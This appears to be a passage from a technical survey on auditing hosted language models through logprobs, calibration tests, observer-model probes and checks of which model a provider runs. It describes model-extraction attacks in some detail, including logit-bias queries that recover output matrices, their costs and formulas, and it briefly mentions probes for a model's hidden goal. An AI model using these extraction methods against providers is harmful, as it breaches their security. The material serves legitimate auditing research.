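Losing the final answer's logprobs probably matters less than it seems for models that reason before answering, because the decision tokens discussed earlier gave almost no indication of whether the answer was right. An auditor would learn more from the logprobs of the reasoning, but OpenAI doesn't return those or the reasoning in readable form.

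### What logprobs reveal about a model

Providers have at least one known reason for caution. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary customer access to extract the output matrix, the last layer of weights, from two OpenAI models. They needed logprobs and `logit_bias`, a setting that adds a chosen amount to a token's logit, for example to make a word less likely to appear.

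The attack works because each list of logits is much longer than the hidden state from which the output matrix produces it. If hidden states had only two numbers, every list of logits would be a mixture of the same two lists, and the logits from two unrelated prompts could be combined to produce any other list. The hidden states of Pythia-1.4B, an open model, have 2,048 numbers. As the researchers collected its logits for more prompts, the number of independent lists stopped growing at 2,048. The same calculation also recovers the output matrix, up to a linear transformation that the attacker can't determine.

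Interfaces return a few logprobs instead of all the logits, so the attacker has to reconstruct the rest. Suppose the most likely token is $R$, and token $i$ is too unlikely to appear in the top five. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to token $i$, which brings it into the list, and reads both logprobs, $y_R$ and $y_i$. The original gap between the two logits is

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before $B$, but its definitions give a plus.) If token $i$'s logit is 12 below $R$'s and the bias is 15, the logprobs are about −3.05 for $R$ and −0.05 for $i$. Subtracting $i$'s logprob from $R$'s gives −3, and adding the bias gives the original gap of 12. With five logprobs per reply, each query gives four such gaps, and repeating this across the vocabulary recovers all the logits up to a shared constant.

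Carlini and colleagues extracted the matrices of OpenAI's small models ada and babbage for less than $20 in total. They found the length of a GPT-3.5 model's hidden states for about $200 and estimated that extracting its full matrix would cost about $2,000. OpenAI approved the tests and confirmed the sizes. The attack recovers only the last layer, and they knew of no obvious way to extend it to the layers below.

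Carlini and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI, for example, began to report logprobs from before the bias takes effect, which defeats the method above. OpenAI had already removed a feature that was more useful to auditors. Until 2023, its interface could return logprobs for the prompt's own tokens, so a customer could score any finished text. Carlini and colleagues compare this removal to a defence against their attack but don't give OpenAI's reason for it.

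OpenAI's GPT-6 guidance and the reply on Google's forum also don't explain why the newest models return no logprobs. The attack doesn't fully explain it, because a provider could block the attack's cheapest form by refusing requests that combine logprobs with a bias. A more likely reason is that logprobs help others copy a model, though neither company states this motive in these sources. A copy trained on text learns which token the original chose at each position. With 20 logprobs per position, it also learns the probabilities the original assigned to 19 other tokens, so it learns more from each paid reply.

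*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an interface can reveal a model's architectural properties even if it returns only one logprob per generated token, with no alternatives and no logit bias. The method, NightVision, sends prompts made of unusual characters, such as Braille and emoji, which spread the model's probability over many tokens. It samples each prompt repeatedly until it has logprobs for the same set of tokens from every prompt, then analyses them much as Carlini and colleagues did. It also uses the delay before the first token to help estimate the number of layers and the total number of parameters.

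Ellis and colleagues tested the attack on 32 open models but on no commercial service. Their estimates of the hidden states' length were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. Their estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with more than three billion parameters. The attack needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million. The researchers' conclusion that current interfaces don't fully hide a model's architecture also depends on getting a logprob for each token, which GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 and Anthropic's models don't provide.

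A provider that hides logprobs but keeps the bias setting can still expose the model's logits. Carlini and colleagues could recover logits from the generated tokens alone by adjusting biases until the model generated a different token, although this took about 15 times as many queries. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, also recover the shared constant that softmax discards.

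Chen and Gong use rounding in 32-bit arithmetic to recover raw logits. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about one millionth apart near 10 and two millionths apart near 20. Adding a bias of 0.0000007 therefore changes a logit near 10, but rounding cancels the change near 20, and the winning token can show which happened. Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic, at most 52 queries recover a pair of logits exactly. In principle, an auditor could use this method to compute LogTokU, which needs raw logits, for a hosted model that accepts biases. However, Chen and Gong tested recovery on 11 public models, not on a commercial service.

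### What a short list leaves out

Five or 20 alternatives are usually enough for a yes-or-no question, but whether they are enough in general depends on what the auditor wants to compute. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) had open models give yes-or-no verdicts on solutions to mathematics problems and compared scores from the full distribution with scores from the top 20 and top 40 tokens. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0001, because "yes" and "no" were nearly always at the top of the list.

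A short list of token probabilities leaves out more when a question has more possible answers. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked GPT-6 Luna to place a text on a nine-point scale, the list had only five entries, so at least four points had no listed probability. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the listed probabilities of all the valid answers. If the total is below 0.90, the researchers exclude the case from any analysis that needs the full distribution rather than guess the missing part. This rule is sensible, but it removes the cases in which the model's probabilities were most spread out.

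When a hosted model returns only the most likely tokens, the entropy of the full distribution can be very uncertain. Suppose the five listed tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, and another 100,000 tokens share the remaining 0.40. No unlisted token can exceed 0.04, so the entropy ranges from 2.4 nats, if ten of them have 0.04 each, to 6.1 nats, if all 100,000 have equal shares. Treating the unlisted tokens as one "other" token, as Toney-Wails and Wails did for tokens outside the top 20, would give 1.5 nats, which is below the lowest possible value. If the listed tokens cover 0.99 of the probability, however, the unlisted ones add at most about 0.16 nats. An auditor should therefore record the list's total probability along with the entropy.

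Probabilities can also cluster so close to 1 that rounding hides their differences, whatever the length of the list. In *The Score Granularity Gap*, 65% to 94% of the probabilities from the two models that returned logprobs were above 0.99, and rounding to four decimals made many different scores identical. With rounded scores from GPT-4o mini, an operator who tolerated 5% errors could accept at most 5% of the answers automatically. Recalculating the probabilities at a higher temperature before rounding raised that share to between 63% and 75%. The temperature doesn't change the order of the scores, so an operator who stores the exact logprobs gains nothing from recalculating.

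Local models can give probabilities just as extreme as those from hosted models. In *Auditing the Judge*, 96% of Gemma 3's verdicts on school mathematics had a "yes" probability of at most 0.02 or at least 0.98, even with the full distribution available. Other local models give less extreme probabilities. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked which of two parties was more right-wing, 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% of Qwen3.8-27B's.

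### Text that the model did not just write

Without logprobs for text they supply, auditors can't compute the perplexity of a document, recalculate the logprobs of an earlier reply, or compare the probability of a claim with and without a source in the prompt.

If a hosted model still returns the probabilities of alternative tokens, an auditor can score an existing text one token at a time. They send the first part of the text, look for the actual next token in the returned list, add that token to the text and repeat. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 requests, and if a token isn't in the list, the auditor learns only that it was less likely than the least likely token listed. Chat formatting may also prevent the auditor from presenting the unfinished text as the model's own reply, which changes the probabilities.

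*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity* uses a cheaper replacement. Its main test measures how the probability of an agent's action changes when the researchers remove parts of the context that should not influence the action. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they asked whether the context supported the proposed action and computed

$$\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

from the first token of the answer, once with the full context and once with the reduced one. This needs only two requests per action. However, it measures the model's judgment of the action rather than how likely the model was to choose it, and the researchers say that the two tests are not equivalent. The replacement can also fail when "yes" or "no" is missing from the returned list, as happened with some of GPT-4o mini's answers.

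### Asking the model for a number

Repeated sampling, as in discrete semantic entropy, needs only text, and so does asking the model how confident it is, which takes just one reply. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for an answer, a justification of at most 30 words, and a whole number from 1 to 100 for the probability that the answer was correct. Some replies didn't follow the format, so the main comparisons left out any model with fewer than 6,400 usable replies.

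A model's stated probability can be better calibrated than the probability from its logprobs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a model judge 490 pairs of answers and compared the two probabilities that answer A was better. The table groups the pairs by probability.

| Probability range | Average stated | A was better | Average from logprobs | A was better |
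|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average gap was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for logprobs. When the logprobs implied near certainty that A was better, A was better only 61% of the time. However, the average weights each range equally, and the middle ranges of the logprob column may contain few pairs because probabilities from logprobs tend to be extreme.

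Denney and DiGiuseppe found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-6 Luna with JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of text. Luna's token probabilities were worse calibrated than JEV's probabilities on all eight tasks with human labels. On a separate task, sorting terrorist attacks into nine types, Luna wrote its probabilities in the reply and was better calibrated than JEV. The tasks differ, so the written format may not be the only reason for the change.

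Stated confidence can be unreliable too. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite a study in which reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence when their answers were wrong. A model can also learn to write "90%" as a habit of style, and a threshold can't separate good answers from bad ones if every answer gets 90%. An auditor should therefore use labelled questions to check that correct answers get higher stated confidence than wrong ones before relying on these numbers.

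### One yes-or-no answer per question

An auditor can sometimes test hidden probabilities without seeing them. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, do this with `logit_bias`. They ask a question with two possible answers, such as A for true and B for false, and make the model give the more likely one. If the logits are $z_A$ and $z_B$, the probability of A is

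$$S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)}}$$

To find out whether $S$ is at least $t$, they add the bias

$$b_t = -\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

to A's logit. For a threshold of 0.8 the bias is −1.39. If A's logit is 2 higher than B's, the hidden probability is 0.88, and the model still answers A. If the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73, and the bias tips the answer to B.

An auditor can measure calibration over many labelled questions with one such query per question. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 questions at a threshold of 0.8 and another 1,000 similar ones at 0.9. The model answers A to 400 questions at 0.8, of which 315 are true, and to 250 at 0.9, of which 225 are true. By subtraction, about 150 questions per thousand have hidden probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9. About 90 of these (60%) are true, whereas a calibrated model would be right about 85% of the time.

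An auditor can also use random thresholds to estimate the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the hidden probability $S$ and the outcome. If the claim is true, the auditor records $2(1-t)$ when $S$ is below the threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. If the claim is false, the auditor records $2t$ when $S$ is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. For a true claim with $S = 0.7$, the average over all thresholds is 0.09, which equals $(1-0.7)^2$. Any single record is a crude estimate, but the errors average out over many questions.

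Plaud and colleagues tested this on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, treating the models' probabilities as hidden. With one query per question, the method estimated calibration error much more accurately than stated confidence did. Recovering the logits through repeated queries required four or five queries per question to match that accuracy. They used the same records to choose a temperature that corrects overconfidence, and achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with full access.

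This is consistent with the finding that a model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its token probabilities. Plaud and colleagues used stated confidence to estimate how well calibrated the hidden token probabilities are. Stated confidence can be a poor estimate of those probabilities even when it is closer to how often the model is right.

The method works only for questions with two answers and only where the interface accepts a bias. Plaud and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 documentation of the setting, but Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers no longer offer it. An auditor therefore has to test whether the model in question supports it. The calibration estimate also applies to a set of answers as a whole, not to individual answers. To check a single claim, the auditor can ask the model whether the claim is true and set the threshold at 0.9, which amounts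 to P(True) with a yes-or-no result.

### Access to internals without the weights

None of these substitutes provides a hidden state, so an auditor can't use them to run a probe on a closed model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that serious audits need access to a model's internals. With gradients, an auditor can search more efficiently than by trial and error for inputs that cause failures. Access to the internals lets the auditor study how the model produces an output, and fine-tuning can reveal abilities the model doesn't show in ordinary use. They also want auditors to see training methods, data and the developer's own test results.

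The argument is strong for questions that can't be answered from text alone, such as whether a model's denial conflicts with something it represents as true. It is weaker for finding problems in the first place, since varied prompting worked best in AuditBench.

The main objection to giving auditors weights or hidden states is security. Anyone who can copy the weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards. Hidden states can also expose some of the weights. With 4,096 independent final hidden states and the matching logits, an auditor of a model the size of Qwen3-8B could solve directly for the output matrix, without the work that Carlini and colleagues had to do. Casper and colleagues answer that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce the risk. An auditor could run tests remotely without being able to download the weights, work in a secure room at the company, or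 sign a contract that forbids disclosure.

Researchers already inspect open-weight models remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research project based at Northeastern University, runs large models on shared hardware. A researcher uses its library, NNsight, to write a short program specifying which hidden states to record or change, and the server runs the program and returns the results. Researchers don't have to buy the hardware themselves, but NDIF doesn't give them access to the hidden states of closed models.

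A provider of closed models could let auditors submit trained probes and return one score per text instead of the hidden states themselves. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a probe is only 4,097 numbers. The provider would have to limit how many probes each auditor can submit, because 4,096 probes that each read a single number would together reveal the whole hidden state. The provider would also have to help with training, since an auditor can't fit a probe without hidden states from labelled examples. The auditor could supply the labelled texts and have the provider train the probe, but would then have to trust the provider to train and run it correctly.

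## Reading a hosted model's text with a local model

An auditor who can't get a hosted model's hidden states can run its text through a local observer model and use the observer's hidden states instead. Obeso and colleagues' results suggest this can work, since their probes did nearly as well on replies written by other models.

An observer's task is easiest when the auditor also has the source the answer should follow, such as the documents a search system retrieved for the hosted model. The observer then needs little knowledge of the subject, because it only has to represent whether the source supports the answer.

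### One pass over source, question and answer

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, join the retrieved passages, the question and the finished answer into one text and run it through the observer, which generates nothing. They take the hidden states $h_t$ of the answer's $T$ tokens from a middle layer and average them:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

The average leaves out the passages and the question, which come before the answer and so have the same hidden states whether the answer is faithful or invented.

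The next step puts the numbers in the average on a common scale. Principal component analysis then reduces them to 512 numbers by keeping the directions in which the training examples vary most. A logistic regression on those numbers gives the probability that the answer contains something the passages don't support. The probe amounts to one weighted sum of the averaged hidden state and takes less than half a millisecond, while the observer's forward pass takes 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, depending on the observer's size.

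The training data are 15,090 answers from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked every unsupported passage in the output of six models. An answer counts as hallucinated if it has at least one such passage. On 2,700 other answers, 34.9% of them hallucinated, the AUROC was 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer, 0.884 with the 7B version, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. An auditor whose graphics card is too small for the 14B model therefore loses only 0.015 in AUROC by using the 3B model.

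The reduction to 512 numbers prevents the probe from memorising its examples. Without it, the probe for the 14B observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training answers and 0.801 on the test answers. A well-chosen penalty on large weights did slightly better than the reduction (0.886 to 0.900 across the four observers), but choosing it requires a search.

In a comparison on 5,000 training answers, averaging across tokens scored 0.733 to 0.803, while reading only the second-last token scored 0.632 to 0.703. Averaging did better even though it risks diluting a single error. Reading the last layer instead of a middle one lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.08.

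### Entailment checkers, span detectors and direct questions

Other detectors also compare an answer with its source but use only the text. MiniCheck is an entailment checker, a model that returns one score for whether a document supports a claim. LettuceDetect is a span detector, which marks the unsupported words. The auditor can also ask the observer whether any part of the answer lacks support and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Rathmayr and colleagues ran all of these on the same test answers. F1, computed here with a threshold of 0.5, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

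| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked outright | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B, combined with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 |

Asking the four observers outright gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, so the hidden states hold information that the models' verdicts don't convey. The size of this gap is less certain because the researchers used the same prompt for every model. Llama's 0.418 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the prompt suited it badly.

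The comparison also favours the probe and LettuceDetect, because both were trained on RAGTruth's own training answers, while MiniCheck and the prompted observers were not. HaluEval is a fairer test of the probes, because it was not used to train them. They scored 0.837 to 0.943 on its question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. The summary scores are the most worrying, because the probes' RAGTruth training had included summaries.

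A weighted average of the two scores, with 0.45 on LettuceDetect's and 0.55 on the probe's, gives the best result. The two probably complement each other because LettuceDetect scores an answer by its most suspicious token, while the probe averages over the whole answer. The researchers chose the weights using the test answers, but equal weights give almost the same AUROC.

### Other generators and rare errors

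RAGTruth's six generators make errors at very different rates, which inflates the overall figures. Someone who knew only which model wrote each answer, and ranked the answers by that model's error rate, would already reach an AUROC of about 0.72. This is higher than MiniCheck's score. An auditor who checks a single hosted model should look at the results for each generator:

| Generator | Hallucinated answers | LettuceDetect | Probe (14B) | Combined |
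|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Average | 34.9% | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.896 |

The probe's training data included other answers from all six generators. To test it on an unfamiliar generator, the researchers retrained it without one generator at a time. Every RAGTruth source has answers from all six, so in one version they also removed the test sources from the training data. The AUROC fell by 0.003 on average, with changes ranging from −0.018 to +0.013 depending on the generator. An unseen generator therefore probably lowers the AUROC by no more than about 0.02, and may not lower it at all. However, all six generators date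 from 2023, and a current hosted model may make different kinds of errors.

Current models may also make fewer errors, and the probe performs worst where errors are rare. On GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, its F1 was only 0.40, and the combination's was 0.56 to 0.58. An F1 of 0.40 could mean, for example, that a detector finds 70% of the hallucinated answers but only 28% of the answers it flags are hallucinated. The threshold of 0.5 suits a collection in which a third of the answers are bad, so anyone auditing a better model would have to set a new threshold.

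### Invented details and contradictions

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) probed a model other than the generator for this purpose before Rathmayr and colleagues, who write that they know of no earlier work that does so. Its observers were mainly Gemma 2 models, and its probe reads the hidden state at the full stop of the last sentence.

The researchers tested with artificial errors. For two collections of news articles, a GPT-4.1 model replaced one sentence of each summary with either a supported sentence or one containing an invented detail. The researchers also built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories in which the last sentence may contradict a fact given at the start. For example, a man who has been bald for ten years goes for a haircut.

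The probe's F1 was 0.97 and 0.99 on the two news collections. On ContraTales, F1 was 0.75 with the 9B observer and 0.84 with the 27B observer. If half of the stories end in a contradiction, flagging every story would give an F1 of 0.67, so the 9B observer's result is modest.

Part of the gap probably comes from wording, since an invented detail usually brings new words into a summary. A detector that only measured how many of the summary's words were missing from the article reached 0.78 on one of the news collections. The probe doesn't rely on new words alone, because it lost little accuracy when trained on one news collection and tested on the other, while the word-based detector fell to 0.42.

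Two of the study's other results suggest that the probe partly measures repetition. Among a million passages of ordinary text, those with the lowest scores consistently contained repeated phrases. Shifting a model's hidden states along the probe's direction towards "hallucinated" as it wrote summaries also raised the share of summaries with hallucinations to 86%. Shifting them the other way lowered it to 35%, but 84% of the summaries then repeated themselves. A faithful summary repeats its source in some sense, so this cue works well on news, but it works less well on a story whose ending reuses the earlier words and contradicts them.

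Training the 9B observer on 1,000 consistent ContraTales endings, without any labelled contradictions, raised its F1 to 0.89. This may overstate the improvement. If half of the 2,000 stories end consistently, the observer was trained on every consistent ending in the test and could have recognised them.

RAGTruth is better evidence for an auditor than the news results because its errors arose naturally. ContraTales is still useful because it shows that a probe can score almost perfectly on invented details and yet miss many plain contradictions.

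### Borrowing a local model's confidence

Often the auditor has no source to compare the text with. The auditor can then ask the hosted model how confident it is, but the confidence scores it gives tend to cluster. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) reports that GPT-4 gave the same confidence, 0.9, for half of the answers collected.

They replaced the hosted model's confidence with that of Llama 2 70B, which they call a surrogate. Both models answer the same multiple-choice question. The auditor keeps the hosted model's answer and attaches the probability that Llama gave to its own choice. A mixture of the two numbers uses both models:

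$$C = (1-\alpha)\,C_{\text{hosted}} + \alpha\,C_{\text{local}}$$

These are the average AUROCs over twelve sets of questions:

| Hosted model | Stated confidence | Llama 2's probability | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

For GPT-4, the surrogate alone improved on stated confidence by only 0.011, and the mixture by 0.053. (The paper's headline figures for GPT-4, which rise from 80.5% to 82.1% and 83.4%, are a different measure. They give the average accuracy when the model answers only its most confident questions, and random confidence would score 73.5%.)

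Even a tiny $\alpha$ helps, because it breaks ties. Suppose GPT-4's stated confidence is 0.9 for two answers, and Llama's probabilities on the same questions are 0.95 and 0.40. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the scores become 0.90005 and 0.8995, so the auditor can rank the answers. Breaking ties alone raised GPT-4's AUROC to 0.692.

Llama's probability is useful because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. It doesn't depend on the hosted model's answer. If GPT-4 chooses B and Llama gives D a probability of 0.8, GPT-4's answer gets a confidence of 0.8 even though Llama's answer is different. The surrogate therefore measures how hard the question is, and only for hosted models that have difficulty with the same questions as Llama.

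### Training the local model to match the hosted one

Scoring the hosted model's actual answer avoids that problem. In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) first train a small local model to write like the hosted one. They send 100 prompts to the hosted model and keep ten typical replies to each. The local model, usually Llama 3 3B, learns to predict these replies. A second small model learns to tell the hosted model's replies from the local model's imitations, and the local model gets an extra reward for imitations that the second model mistakes for hosted replies.

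The auditor then runs a new answer from the hosted model through the local model and uses the LogTokU formulas to compute a score from the local model's logits.

With a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the hosted model, the AUROC was 0.808 on TruthfulQA, 0.699 on biomedical questions and 0.689 on trivia, an average of 0.732. The best method that compared several sampled answers averaged about 0.62. The study doesn't compare its method with stated confidence.

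The imitation training contributes less than these figures suggest. On TruthfulQA, the same 3B model scored 0.778 without it, so the training added 0.03, about as much as the result varied between runs. Half of the training prompts came from the dataset used for testing, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar questions. An auditor could reasonably start with a local model that hasn't had this training.

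### Training the local model to judge answers

Training on labelled answers has produced much larger gains. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an observer with 8 billion parameters on right and wrong answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Given a question and an answer, the observer predicts a token that stands for "correct" or "incorrect", and the probability of "correct" is the answer's score. The observer needs no source and no additional samples from the hosted model.

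On 1,953 new answers to difficult questions, this method reached an AUROC of 0.863. The hosted models' stated confidence reached 0.610, or 0.644 after a correction fitted to labelled answers, so the measured gain is 0.22 to 0.25. Part of that gain depends on information an auditor may not have. The observer's input also includes the names of the benchmark and the hosted model, which indicate roughly how often such answers are right. Without these names, the AUROC was 0.813, still about 0.2 above stated confidence.

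The observer also did well on thirteen models absent from its training, with an average AUROC of 0.814. This required varied training data. An observer trained only on answers from the four strongest models reached an AUROC of 0.649 on unseen models, because those answers covered too narrow a range of errors.

It is less clear how the observer detects wrong answers. A version with only 0.8 billion parameters did almost as well as the largest, and a model that small is unlikely to answer correctly the questions that Opus 5 gets wrong. The observer probably relies on the kind of question and on signs in the answer. Removing expressions such as "maybe" hardly changed the results, so they are not the main sign. Difficulty is not the whole explanation either, because the observer still ranked right answers above wrong ones when different models had answered the same question.

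Untrained stand-in methods did badly on these questions. Hayes and colleagues sampled several answers from a local model and scored the hosted model's answer by how much those samples disagreed with each other. The AUROC was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. A local model's uncertainty may be a poor guide to a much stronger model's errors, although sampling also failed when the researchers used it on a local model's own answers to these hard questions.

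### What an observer has no access to

An observer checks an answer against the supplied source or against what the observer learned in training. If the source is wrong, an answer that repeats its error passes. If the observer learned the same common error as the hosted model, it may give that error a good score.

Access to the generator's hidden states seems to help little in detecting ordinary mistakes. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes in the usual test, where a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is right.

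In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much is lost by using another model's hidden states. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. Over all questions, the model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe trained on the other model's hidden states could do well by predicting whether that other model would be right. On trivia questions where only one of two models was right, the model's own hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.034 on average across layers. On mathematics questions where only one was right, they gave no advantage.

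A knowing falsehood is different, because the evidence of it may exist only inside the model that generated the text. A local model reading the text can detect a falsehood that the transcript contradicts. But when true and false denials read almost alike, as with the Bird Labs model, the local model cannot recover the hidden goal that makes one of them false.

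## Checking which model produced a text

Customers of a hosting service usually can't see which model wrote a reply. Many companies host open-weight models, and they can cut costs by running a smaller model than they advertise, or by quantizing the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Companies can also change a model's output by accident. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

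If the weights are public, an auditor can run a local copy of the model that the provider claims to run. The auditor scores the received text with this copy to check whether the model would have produced those tokens under the stated settings. This check doesn't assess whether the text is true.

### Why two honest runs differ

A provider may be running the same model as the local copy even if the two give different replies to the same prompt. Replies can differ even at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one engine ran the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared replies from hosting services with those from local copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 100 prompts at temperature 0, and none matched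 exactly.

Rounding can make the same model produce different text from the same prompt. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives 0 in total, because the format cannot store −99,999,999 and rounds it back to −100,000,000. A model adds thousands of numbers at each step, in an order that depends on the graphics card, the software, and how many other customers' requests the server is processing in the same batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one is chosen, and every later token then continues a different text.

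Scoring the provider's reply avoids most of this problem. The local copy predicts each token from the preceding tokens the provider returned, so a flipped token counts as one small discrepancy and the rest of the reply can still be compared. Scoring tokens is also three to five times as fast as generating them.

### Token-DiFR and the shared seed

At temperature 0, the auditor only has to check whether each token was the local copy's most probable token, or close to it. At higher temperatures, the model draws tokens at random, so an unlikely token alone isn't evidence that a different model produced the text, and the auditor needs to reproduce the draw.

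vLLM and many other engines draw a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the token with the highest sum. A seed, the starting value of the random number generator, fixes all of these numbers. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore add the same ones. Karvonen and colleagues call their method Token-DiFR, and its score for a token $c$ that the provider returned is

$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + \tau g_i) - (z_c + \tau g_c)$$

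where $z_i$ is the local copy's logit for token $i$, $g_i$ the random number and $\tau$ the temperature.

In the earlier example, the logits for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" were 4, 2 and 1. If the seed gives random numbers of 0.10, 2.05 and 0.30, the sums are 4.10, 4.05 and 1.30. The score is 0 if the provider returned "Canberra", 0.05 if it returned "Sydney" and 2.80 if it returned "Melbourne". Rounding could explain a score of 0.05 but not one of 2.80. Without the seed, "Melbourne" would seem plausible, because the model writes it 4% of the time.

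The auditor caps very high scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs. The table gives AUROCs for telling faulty batches of tokens from honest ones with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The third fault is an 8-bit cache, which compresses the stored attention data for earlier tokens.

| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
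|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Detecting even 4-bit weights takes hundreds of tokens because most tokens match the auditor's. With Llama 3.1 8B, the match rate was 99% for honest setups and 92% for the 4-bit version.

The auditor partly decides what counts as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unquantized copy run in Transformers matched the vLLM reference on 95% of tokens, while a vLLM copy with the 8-bit cache matched on 96%. Karvonen and colleagues left the Transformers runs out of the honest group in their main results, so those results apply to providers whose software resembles the auditor's. When the hardware matched too, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the changed temperature.

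If the provider doesn't share seeds, the auditor can instead use the mean negative logprob of the returned tokens. This can need five to ten times as many tokens, and a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature. Quantization tends to make the text slightly less probable, and lowering the temperature makes it more probable. When the researchers tuned the temperature so that the two effects cancelled, the mean logprob detected almost nothing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

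Sampling at temperature 0 needs no seed, so anyone can already use this check on a hosted open-weight model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's scores were close to those of the unquantized model, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Scores for Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference, so a high score doesn't prove that a provider is running a worse model. A provider could also keep its score low by running the full model only for requests at temperature 0 and a worse one for the rest.

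### TOPLOC's fingerprints

A cooperative provider can send evidence from the model's hidden states along with the text. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider takes the last layer's hidden state at every 32nd token and keeps only its 128 largest values, which rounding affects least. The provider then encodes the positions and sizes of these values as the coefficients of a polynomial. The resulting fingerprint is 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the full hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B.

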